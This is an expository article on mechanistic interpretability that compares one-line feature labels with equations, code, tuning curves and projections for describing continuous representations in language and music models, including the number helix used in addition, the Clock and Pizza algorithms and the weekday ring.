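# Equations, code and plots as explanations of continuous neural representations

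## What a one-line label leaves out

Interpretability research studies what the activity inside a neural network represents. Its explanations are usually short English phrases, such as "responds to plural nouns" for one part of a language model. A phrase works well when a part responds to one kind of text and stays at zero otherwise. When a part's activity varies gradually with some quantity, researchers also use an equation, a short program, a plot of activity against the quantity, or a picture of the activity in two or three dimensions. The format that matches the network most closely is often not the easiest for a person to use.

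### Activations, features and labels

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every part of the network outputs one or more numbers, called that part's activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which the central activation is the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to.

A feature is any measurable quantity inside the network, such as one neuron's activation or how far the residual stream extends along one direction. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined one that rewrites the 3,584 numbers in the residual stream of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, in terms of 16,384 features. An encoder computes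 a strength for each feature, and a decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the original numbers. Training favours accurate rebuilding with very few non-zero strengths, typically under 1% of the features on any one token.

Features come out of training without names, and 16,384 are too many to name by hand, so researchers have another language model, the explainer, name them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do this for the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied the method to sparse autoencoders. They ran the network over 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they selected 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, highlighted the active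 tokens, listed the activation strengths, and gave all this to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a short description, the label. A scorer, also a language model, then received the label with a mixture of excerpts and had to pick out the ones on which the feature was active. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

A label depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the most strongly activating excerpts are concise and describe those excerpts accurately but miss the rest of the feature's range, while labels based on excerpts sampled evenly across the range can be too broad to mean much. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that when a feature responds to several things, strongly activating excerpts almost always reveal only the dominant one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines both approaches by giving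 the explainer up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the feature's active range, then asking for one sentence.

How a label is scored matters as much for gradual features. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes/no classifier of texts. They reason that a feature is zero almost everywhere, so a rule that predicts either zero or the feature's average non-zero activation should capture most of its variation. This is sensible for a feature like "plural nouns", but it means a label can get a perfect score without anyone checking how the activation rises and falls.

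### Quantities that vary by degrees

A continuous representation is activity that changes gradually as some underlying quantity changes. For example, 37 is close to 38 and far from 90, so a network that compares or adds numbers can use activity that is similar for neighbouring numbers. Weekdays are also ordered, but Sunday leads back to Monday, so one would expect their representation to form a loop. A less familiar example is position in a line of text. A model that has read many documents wrapped at a fixed width predicts line breaks better if it keeps count of the characters since the last one.

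As the quantity varies, the activations trace a curve through activation space, or a surface if there are two quantities. Researchers call this a manifold. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found one for position within a line of text in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with ten features that are each most active over a different stretch of the line.

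### One feature written four ways

The formats are easy to compare on an invented feature that is simpler than the real ones. Its activation is e^(−(p − 40)²/72), where p is the number of characters since the last line break. This is a bell curve that peaks at position 40 and has a standard deviation of 6, since 72 is 2 × 6². The activation is 1 at position 40, about 0.61 at 34 and 46, and about 0.01 at 58.

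An explainer given excerpts from text wrapped at 80 characters might produce the label "active near the middle of the line". From this, a reader can predict that the feature is strong at position 40 and close to zero at 3, but not what its activation is at 46 or whether 28, where it is 0.14, counts as near. "Middle of the line" is also ambiguous because the middle depends on the wrap width. It is position 30 in text wrapped at 60 characters, where the activation is 0.25, and position 60 in text wrapped at 120, where the activation is below 0.01.

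The argument for yes/no scoring holds up here in one respect. On an 80-character line with every position equally common, a rule that outputs 0.75 from position 32 to 48 and 0.04 everywhere else accounts for about 86% of the variance in the activation. A yes/no description of this feature could therefore be rather good if it included the two cut-offs, which the label omits.

The formula exp(−(p − 40)²/72) gives a number for every position p. Its two constants set the centre and the width, and describing a second feature of the same kind only requires changing the centre. The main thing it leaves out is how to get p from a piece of text. Readers also need some practice with exponentials to recognise the bell shape.

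Ordinary curve fitting finds such a formula by starting from a chosen structure, like a bell curve, and adjusting the constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the structure. It tries many expressions built from p, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and keeps short ones that fit the data closely. Several expressions can fit nearly equally well. For example, the parabola 1 − (p − 40)²/72 stays within about 0.02 of the bell curve between positions 36 and 44, so data from that range alone would give little reason to prefer the bell curve.

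A Python function can include the step from text to position:

```python
from math import exp

def activation(text):
    line_start = text.rfind("\n") + 1
    p = len(text) - line_start
    return exp(-(p - 40) ** 2 / 72)
```

The function finds the last line break, counts the characters after it, and applies the formula. Anyone can run it on a new text and compare the result with the network. It also specifies details that the formula leaves open, such as that spaces count and that the count starts at the beginning in a text with no line break. But it doesn't make the shape of the response any easier to see, and a reader without a computer has to trace the string handling before applying the formula. A matching output also doesn't show that the network locates the line break and counts from there, since it may reach the same value by different steps.

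A tuning curve plots the feature's average activation against the value of one quantity. To draw it, a researcher runs the network on many texts, groups the tokens by position, and averages the activation within each group. For the invented feature, at intervals of six characters, it looks like this:

```
position   activation
   22        0.01     |
   28        0.14     |###
   34        0.61     |############
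   40        1.00     |####################
   46        0.61     |############
   52        0.14     |###
   58        0.01     |
```

A plot of a feature's average output against token position shows the peak, width and symmetry at once, and a reader can estimate the value at position 44 without arithmetic. It doesn't show the spread behind each average. A feature that outputs 1 on 61% of the tokens at position 46 and 0 on the others has the same average there as one that always outputs 0.61. The plot also shows only how the output varies along the chosen axis. If the feature also responded to closing brackets, the curve would be slightly higher everywhere, and the plot wouldn't show why.

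### From one feature to a bank of them

One such feature cannot determine the position on its own, because its activation is 0.88 at both 37 and 43. Suppose the network has six more features of the same shape, centred at 4, 16, 28, 52, 64 and 76. At position 43 the feature centred at 52 has activation 0.32 and the one centred at 28 has 0.04, while at position 37 those two values are swapped, so the features together easily distinguish the two positions. Yes/no descriptions could not, because with a cut-off at 0.5 the feature centred at 40 is the only active one at all nine positions from 36 to 44. The 14% of variance that looked dispensable for a single feature therefore provides much of the precision of the full set.

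Each position now corresponds to seven numbers, or a point in seven-dimensional space, which nobody can see directly. A low-dimensional projection plots such points along two or three chosen directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to choose them. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. When we plot the 80 positions of the invented bank along the top two directions and join them in order, they form a horseshoe.

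The horseshoe shows that the bank represents a single ordered quantity, that neighbouring positions have similar activity, and that the line stays open, whereas the days of the week would form a loop. No label on a single feature conveys any of this. But the plot doesn't give any feature's activation at any position, and its axes are mixtures of all seven features with no simple meaning. It also distorts distances. Positions 4, 28, 52 and 76 are almost equally far from one another in the full space, because a different feature is near 1 at each, and no flat drawing can place four points that way. The top two directions hold only somewhat more than half of this bank's variation, and a projection should be labelled with that figure because readers can't work it out from the drawing.

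### Fidelity and readability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation predicts the network's activations, or preserves its behaviour, on inputs that nobody used to write it. The basic test is prediction. For the invented feature, this means computing the activation on new texts from the formula or program and comparing it with the real one. With a label, people usually test only whether it predicts when the feature is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* on 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the original evaluation. The labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, which give an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1.

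Those scores differ because the original evaluation used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Ten excerpts will hardly ever contain "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), accordingly rates selected activating examples as weak evidence for a label and successful prediction on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples and near misses.

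Accurate prediction does not show that the network uses the feature. Activation patching tests this by replacing an activation during a run with the value that the explanation predicts and checking whether the network's behaviour stays the same. If the feature has direction d in the residual stream, the patch adds (predicted − actual) × d and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. At position 46, where the predicted activation is 0.61, the model's probability of a line break should hardly change. A sharper test patches in the value from another input. For example, Huang and colleagues use the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it takes when the prompt says 2000 instead should lead the model to answer 2001. In most of the tasks they tested, which included converting miles to kilometres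 and recalling capital cities, swapping the values of neurons picked out by the labels had about as much effect as swapping those of randomly chosen neurons.

A successful patch can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which the patched direction combined two components. One tracked the concept but had no path to the output, and the other had a path to the output but was normally dormant. The patch moved the signal from the first to the second and changed the answer through a route the network had not been using. A failed patch can wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use a feature, because redundant routes may let it work without one it ordinarily uses.

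The remaining test is how an explanation behaves outside the range it was fitted to. The parabola that matched the bell curve between positions 36 and 44 gives −3.5 at position 58, where the true activation is 0.01. If the bell curve rests on text wrapped at 80 characters, its value at position 120 is only a guess. Formulas and programs are easy to test this way because they give a definite value for any position, whereas a tuning curve stops at the edge of the plot. Labels carry a similar but less precise risk. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label may capture only something correlated with what the feature does, and then fail when the data change.

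Readability is how well a person can use the explanation to predict the network without running anything. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts made such predictions from labels with a correlation of 0.81, though on features drawn from the 60 best-scoring. For position 46, a reader can read about 0.6 off the tuning curve, has to work out e to the power −0.5 from the formula, and can only guess "fairly active" from the label. A table with one row for every position on an 80-character line would have excellent fidelity, but hardly anyone could remember it.

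### What labelling research reports now

When OpenAI announced its method for labelling neurons with GPT-4 in May 2023, it acknowledged that neurons "may have very complex behavior that is impossible to describe succinctly". Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons, out of the 307,200 in that release, whose labels scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly.

Explainers have improved since, and much of the current debate is about how far to trust the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the test texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the labels, and compared the effects with those of changing the autoencoder. Together, the evaluation choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder did, on every metric and in both language models tested. In the smaller model,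 the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in one common score, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. On most metrics, the ten best-labelled features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance.

In Kim and colleagues' study, three experts judged by hand whether labels explained features well, making 138 to 168 judgements each, and a classifier extended these to the rest of the 16,384 features. By this estimate, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained. The figure is rough because there were few hand judgements and the classifier's accuracy was poor.

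A correct label can fit more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 human-labelled features and found only 235 distinct labels; "plural nouns" covered 101 features. In the invented bank, "active near the middle of the line" fits the features centred at 28, 40 and 52 about equally well, but their formulas contain different constants. Labels can also be wrong. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found that many labels for real position features were plausible but misdescribed what the features track.

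Longer descriptions can contain false details. In a natural language autoencoder, a method from 2026, one language model describes an activation in prose and another rebuilds the activation from that prose. Training makes the rebuilt activation more accurate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions are readable and informative but contain verifiably false statements about the input text, at a rate that does not fall during training.

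Huang and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether natural language is a good medium for explaining neurons. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the words "related to", and a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to pasta. Explainers could be trained to write in restricted, exact English, but people would then need training to read it. They suggest it may then be better to use a formalism that already has precise rules, such as a programming language.

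## An equation for numbers: the helix in language models

The bell curve in the previous section was invented, so its formula was known in advance. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies a real and much larger object, the whole residual stream on a token that stands for a number. The experiments use three open models on the 10,000 problems of the form a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J answers 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models read numbers of this size as single tokens. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, whose neurons have the simplest form.

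### From a spectrum to a formula

Fourier analysis rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the first 360 whole numbers, took the residual stream after the first layer, and treated each of its 4,096 entries as a sequence indexed by the number. The average spectrum has sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. This is plausible for a model that reads decimal text, because the last digit repeats every ten numbers and even and odd numbers alternate.

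The spectrum is somewhat sensitive to the number of samples. With 361 numbers instead of 360, the peak at period 2 disappears, probably because an odd number of samples has no frequency at exactly that period. The evidence for period 100 is also weaker than for the other periods. It is strong in the spectrum, but any steady upward trend also produces strong long waves, and the researchers chose 100 partly because our number system is decimal. They call the Fourier analysis preliminary and base their conclusion on later tests.

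There is also a trend. The first principal component rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumps at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. Within the two-digit range, they propose this formula for the residual stream h on the token for a:

```
h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a,
         cos(2πa/2),   sin(2πa/2),
         cos(2πa/5),   sin(2πa/5),
         cos(2πa/10),  sin(2πa/10),
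         cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]
```

B(a) is a list of nine values computed from a. C is a matrix of fitted weights that sets how much each value contributes to each entry of the residual stream. With a single period, the points would trace a helix, going round a circle while moving steadily along a line. With four periods, there are four circles and one shared line, which they call a generalized helix.

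For a = 23, the calculation goes as follows:

| Function | Angle | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | – | 23 |
| cos and sin, period 2 | 11.5 turns, or 180° | −1 and 0 |
| cos and sin, period 5 | 4.6 turns, or 216° | −0.809 and −0.588 |
| cos and sin, period 10 | 2.3 turns, or 108° | −0.309 and 0.951 |
| cos and sin, period 100 | 0.23 turns, or 82.8° | 0.125 and 0.992 |

For a = 33, the six values with periods 2, 5 and 10 stay the same because the last digit is the same. Only the first value and the last pair change, to 33, −0.482 and 0.876. The six values therefore encode the last digit, and the other three encode the number's size.

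The second row is zero for every whole number, not just 23, because its function is sin(πa). The column of C that multiplies it therefore has no effect, and the formula has only eight working functions. Kantamneni and Tegmark leave this column out of one of their plots because its magnitude is negligible, but they still count nine functions. The formula also gives a value for 23.5, which has no token, and points between whole numbers on a fitted curve may be meaningless.

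### How short the equation is

To fit C, they first used PCA to reduce the residual stream at each layer to 100 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best maps B(a) to those 100 coordinates, and reversed the PCA to get C at full size. The PCA step loses no information because there are only 100 different vectors to fit at each layer, and they span at most 99 dimensions once their mean is subtracted. There are only 100 because later tokens don't affect earlier positions in a transformer, so the residual stream on the first number does not depend on b.

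The "nine parameters" in their plots are thus nine functions. The regression fits 900 constants, and the full-size C for GPT-J has 4,096 × 9 = 36,864 constants. Each layer has its own C. A table of the 100 vectors would need 409,600 numbers, about eleven times as many as the equation.

A fairer comparison is with PCA, which can also describe the vectors using nine directions. These take up 36,864 numbers as well, plus nine coordinates for each of the 100 numbers, or 900 more. Measured this way, the helix saves about 2%. The real gain is that a formula replaces 900 unexplained coordinates. A reader can see from B(a) alone that 23 and 33 should share most of their representation, but can't predict any particular entry of the residual stream without C. (Whether a score for length should count the constants in C is a separate matter.)

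Four periods may also be too few. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. They ranked the Fourier frequencies in each model's number embeddings, the vectors assigned to number tokens before the first layer, by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. This is the largest cut-off with a perfect match, and it is for the numbers 0 to 999, so it doesn't show how many waves a two-digit formula needs. Still, separately trained models would probably not share 63 frequencies if all but the first few were noise.

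### Whether the model uses the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J adds with the helix. For example, with 23 + 14 as the clean problem and 61 + 14 as the corrupted one, they would run the model on the corrupted problem, replace the residual stream on the token 61 with the formula's vector for 23, and record the increase in the logit of 37, which is the model's raw score for 37 as the next token. They averaged this increase over 100 pairs of problems, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

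They compared the helix with four alternatives. The first is the real activation from the clean run, which shows how much there is to recover. The others are that activation reduced to its first nine principal components, the circles without the straight line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in *a*. The table gives the rise in the logit at each method's best layer, for addition and five other tasks.

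| Task | Real activation | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

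On addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 74% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. The helix beats PCA even though it can't reproduce the activations more accurately, since PCA keeps as much of the variance as any nine directions can. The directions GPT-J needs for addition are therefore evidently not exactly the ones along which its activations vary most.

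PCA outperforms the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The last result is the hardest to reconcile with the formula, because the model only has to repeat a, yet the helix recovers only 68% of the effect. On integer division, the helix does no better than the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations probably have further structure that the helix misses, and they limit their claim to addition. For a mod 2, the helix scores higher than the activation it is meant to imitate, which casts doubt on the measure itself, so small differences in this table shouldn't carry much weight.

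Nine functions fitted to 100 points might succeed through flexibility alone, so they ran two controls. First, they fitted C on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and the helix still beat PCA. Second, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the vector for 23 might be paired with B(71). The shuffled helix had no causal effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement. They also removed the helix directions from the residual stream, which damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

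Similar evidence comes from *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a value off an activation. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik et al., 2025) used probes built from sine waves to recover whole numbers from their embeddings with very high accuracy, which fell to zero when the embeddings were permuted. On numbers left out of training, accuracy was above 90% in most settings. But probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. A helix fitted to prompts like "23+14=" may therefore describe 23 less well when it appears in a recipe. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test this.

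### Peaks in a spectrum are weak evidence

The patching results matter more because peaks at 2, 5 and 10 are nearly unavoidable. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found them in all the transformers, other language models and earlier, simpler word embeddings they examined. They even found them without any model, in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

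To test whether the peaks come with usable structure, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division from its embedding. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect classification. For division by 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored at chance after training on the same text, even though its peak at period 10 was higher.

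They use a simple construction to prove that this can happen. Each number r + 10m, where r is the last digit, gets the embedding A·r + B·m for some constants A and B. The height of the peak at period 10 depends only on A. If B is tiny, all the numbers ending in 3 sit together and a probe can pick them out. If B is large, numbers with different last digits interleave and the probe fails, even though the peak is just as high. So a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work.

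Their experiments on training data support the same conclusion. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers between texts, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. Much of the usable structure therefore comes from the words around particular numbers. They also trained models from scratch on addition in other bases. In base 15, probes cleanly recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, which supports the idea that the periods come from the numeral system.

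On this evidence, the first step of the helix analysis would have meant little by itself. The patching distinguishes GPT-J's helix from the LSTM's peaks, but it does so convincingly only for addition and subtraction.

### From a representation to a computation: the Clock

The formula h = C·B(a) describes how GPT-J represents 23, but not how it adds 23 and 14 to get 37. Several procedures could start from the same two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J uses one called the Clock, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as hours do).

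The Clock adds numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 23 + 14, 23 is at 108° on the circle with period 10 and 14 is at 144°. The sum, 252°, is the position of 7, the last digit of 37. The other circles do the same for their own periods. A network stores cosines and sines, not angles, so it would need an identity like cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. In this example, the identity gives (−0.309)(−0.809) − (0.951)(0.588) = −0.309, the cosine of 252°. The products are needed because adding the two cosines gives −1.118, which is outside the range of a cosine.

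They divide GPT-J's addition into three stages. First, a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy the helices for a and b to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer, then build a helix for a + b in layers 14 to 18. Finally, MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads recovers 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of its 28 MLPs recovers 95%. At some layers, the nine-function helix for a + b predicts the last token's behaviour better than 27 principal components do.

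They also wrote equations for individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) are enough to solve 80% of the prompts when the rest are held at their average values. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of straight lines and cosines in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance. Each neuron's equation is readable, but it has 27 constants, so the full set has about 124,000, more than anyone would read.

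The helix account explains a pattern in GPT-J's errors. Its wrong answers are 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%, as one would expect if the last digit comes from its own circles. The model may use circles because a line alone is not precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, against more than 80% for GPT-J. Even a very small error in position can lead to a neighbouring number.

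The evidence is weakest for the middle stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the models represent a and b as helices and produce a helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the multiplication that the identity requires. The a + b helix has less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm.

### Pizza

An a + b helix doesn't prove that a model uses the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, the Pizza, which starts from the same circles but averages the two points. For 23 and 14 on the period-10 circle, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 126°, halfway between 108° and 144°, and doubling that angle gives 252°. The network doesn't need to multiply the two inputs, because an absolute value is enough and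 ordinary neurons compute one easily.

The cost is that the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 23 and 14 it is 0.95. For 23 and 18, whose positions are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre itself and the angle is lost. In formulas, with w = 2π/T for a circle of period T, the score for a candidate answer c is

```
Clock:  cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))
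```

The additional factor can be used to test which algorithm a network uses, because only the Pizza's confidence should depend on a − b. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Each circle in a Pizza network fails on some pairs, but the network uses several circles that fail on different pairs. The network tested above was right on 33% of problems with one circle and 91% with three.

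A Pizza network also produces a vector that points in the direction of a + b, though its length varies. So Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence for the Clock, a causally important a + b helix on the last token, can't rule out the Pizza. They accept that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble. The difference between the Clock and the Pizza may matter less at a higher level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of regularly spaced candidates, and the groups together pick out one.

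### Heuristics, or the same neurons in words

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules rather than a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and plotted the activation of important neurons against both numbers in the problem. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the answers in that range. They call such a rule a heuristic, and argue that many weak, unrelated heuristics add up to give the right answer the highest logit.

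Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of heuristic by hand, including "the first number is even" and "the result lies in this range", and matched neurons to them automatically. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Turning off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that fit it from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and reduced accuracy less on other problems. They regard Fourier features as a partial view of this larger collection of heuristics, and they acknowledge that hand-made categories may impose human abstractions on the network.

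Some of the disagreement is about format. The heuristic "the first number is even" is the function cos(πa) with a cut-off, and a neuron that responds to a band of results can look like one hump of a long wave when no sum exceeds 198. Heuristics give yes/no labels, whereas the cosine equations keep the gradations but need 27 constants per neuron. The substantive question is whether the pieces fit together into one procedure that can be stated for all pairs of numbers.

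*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current evidence that they do, for Llama-3.1-8B. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that do most of the adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing every other neuron in that MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, two more periods than the helix formula has. Each group writes to its own circle, where its neurons' outputs sum to a vector that points at the correct remainder for that period. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August.

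This is much closer to a mechanism than the helix alone. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream, which is the kind of operation the Clock requires. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each reading. In plain addition, though, all of them mix the two numbers in both readings, so the trigonometric identity has not been isolated. When Feucht and colleagues rewrote the circles to change the answer, they had to exaggerate the new values tenfold, and they suggest that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation. They also suspect that their 28 neurons omit some with long periods, because most of the accuracy lost in the 86% test was on problems with two large numbers.

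### A pitch helix in music models

Musical pitch is another quantity that both rises and repeats, since notes an octave apart sound alike. Psychologists have long drawn it as a helix with one turn per octave. Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, looked for this shape in two models that generate music, Jukebox and MusicGen. They played each model 36 notes, covering three octaves, on each of 92 synthesized instruments and averaged the activations over time. Then they applied PCA, tried all ten ways of choosing three of the first five components, and fitted this curve to the 36 points, where p is the number of the note:

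```
y(p) = h(p)·c + r(p)·(cos θ(p)·u + sin θ(p)·v)

h(p) = h₀ + h₁p      r(p) = r₀ + r₁p      θ(p) = ω(p − p₀)
```

Here h is the height, r the radius and θ the angle. The vectors c, u and v are the helix's axis and the two directions at right angles to it. This formula also has nine parameters, counting each vector as one, but they are not the same kind of thing as the nine functions in the number helix. The constants set the pitch, radius and speed of rotation of a curve in three dimensions, and a reader can sketch the curve from them alone. The constant ω is fitted, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed their periods in advance. However, the formula covers only three components of an activation that has 4,800 entries in Jukebox.

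Yagi and colleagues score the fit with Helicality, the inverse of the mean squared error. Random points score 0.371, and every instrument in both models scores higher. In Jukebox, the hammond organ reaches 9.410 and the ocarina only 0.812. The helix also varies in shape, with one turn per octave for the organ and two for the electric clean guitar. The fitted ω shows this difference, which a label such as "pitch helix" would hide.

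The comparison with random points is a weak test. Each instrument's score is the best over all layers and all ten choices of components, and any smooth curve should be easier to fit than scattered points. A pure tone also scores above the random level, at 0.619, although Yagi and colleagues say that signals without harmonics form no helix. The search for ω covered only one to three turns per octave, so the fit could not find a curve with fewer than one. Yagi and colleagues also did no patching, so we don't know whether either model uses the helix to produce music.

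Yagi and colleagues synthesized notes with chosen sets of harmonics, the additional frequencies that give an instrument its timbre. Harmonics at 2, 4 and 8 times the basic frequency made the helix clearer, and those at 3, 5, 6 and 7 times generally made it less clear. The best artificial sound had components at ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the basic frequency. This sound shares four of its five components with the same sound an octave higher, so some of the circle may already be present in the audio, much as the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 are in the counts of numbers in text. They leave open whether the helix originates in the transformer or in an earlier stage.

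## Days of the week: a curve drawn through seven points

The helix formula gives a vector for 23.5 as well as for 23, although only 23 has a token. This problem is worse for days of the week, because there are only seven. Several groups have drawn the days as points on a ring, and in 2026 researchers began to dispute whether the line between two neighbouring days represents anything.

### A ring among autoencoder features

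Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the ring in two open models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). Two directions are enough to span a circle, but training penalises an autoencoder for using two features at once, so it tends to learn many features in the same plane, each for a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the results with PCA. In one GPT-2 group, the seven days lay round a circle in calendar order. Months and the years of the twentieth century also formed circles. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first tracks how strongly the whole group is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

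They then tested whether models use the ring, with 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B 29 and GPT-2 only 8, so a model can have the ring without being able to count days. They trained a probe on the starting day's token to read the point (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)) from the activation, where d is the day's number. They moved that point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also moved the point in Mistral to positions off the ring, from the centre out to twice the radius, and found that the angle determined which day the model rated most likely.

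The activations for the days of the week form seven clusters with nothing in between, so Engels and colleagues looked for inputs that might fill the gaps. They gave Mistral phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version lay towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the ring represents time as continuous.

### Steering along a fitted curve

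Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used the ring for steering, which means changing an activation during a run to change the output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same kind of question about days, recorded the residual stream at layer 28 of 32 on the last token before the answer, and reduced these activations to 64 dimensions with PCA. Each day is the answer to seven of the 49 questions, and averaging those seven activations gives one point per day.

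They joined the seven points with a periodic cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomial curves whose slopes and curvatures match wherever two pieces meet, including where the last piece joins the first. They fitted a second closed spline to the model's outputs. For each answer day, they averaged the probabilities for each of the seven day names and for everything else, then took square roots, which makes ordinary distance a reasonable measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

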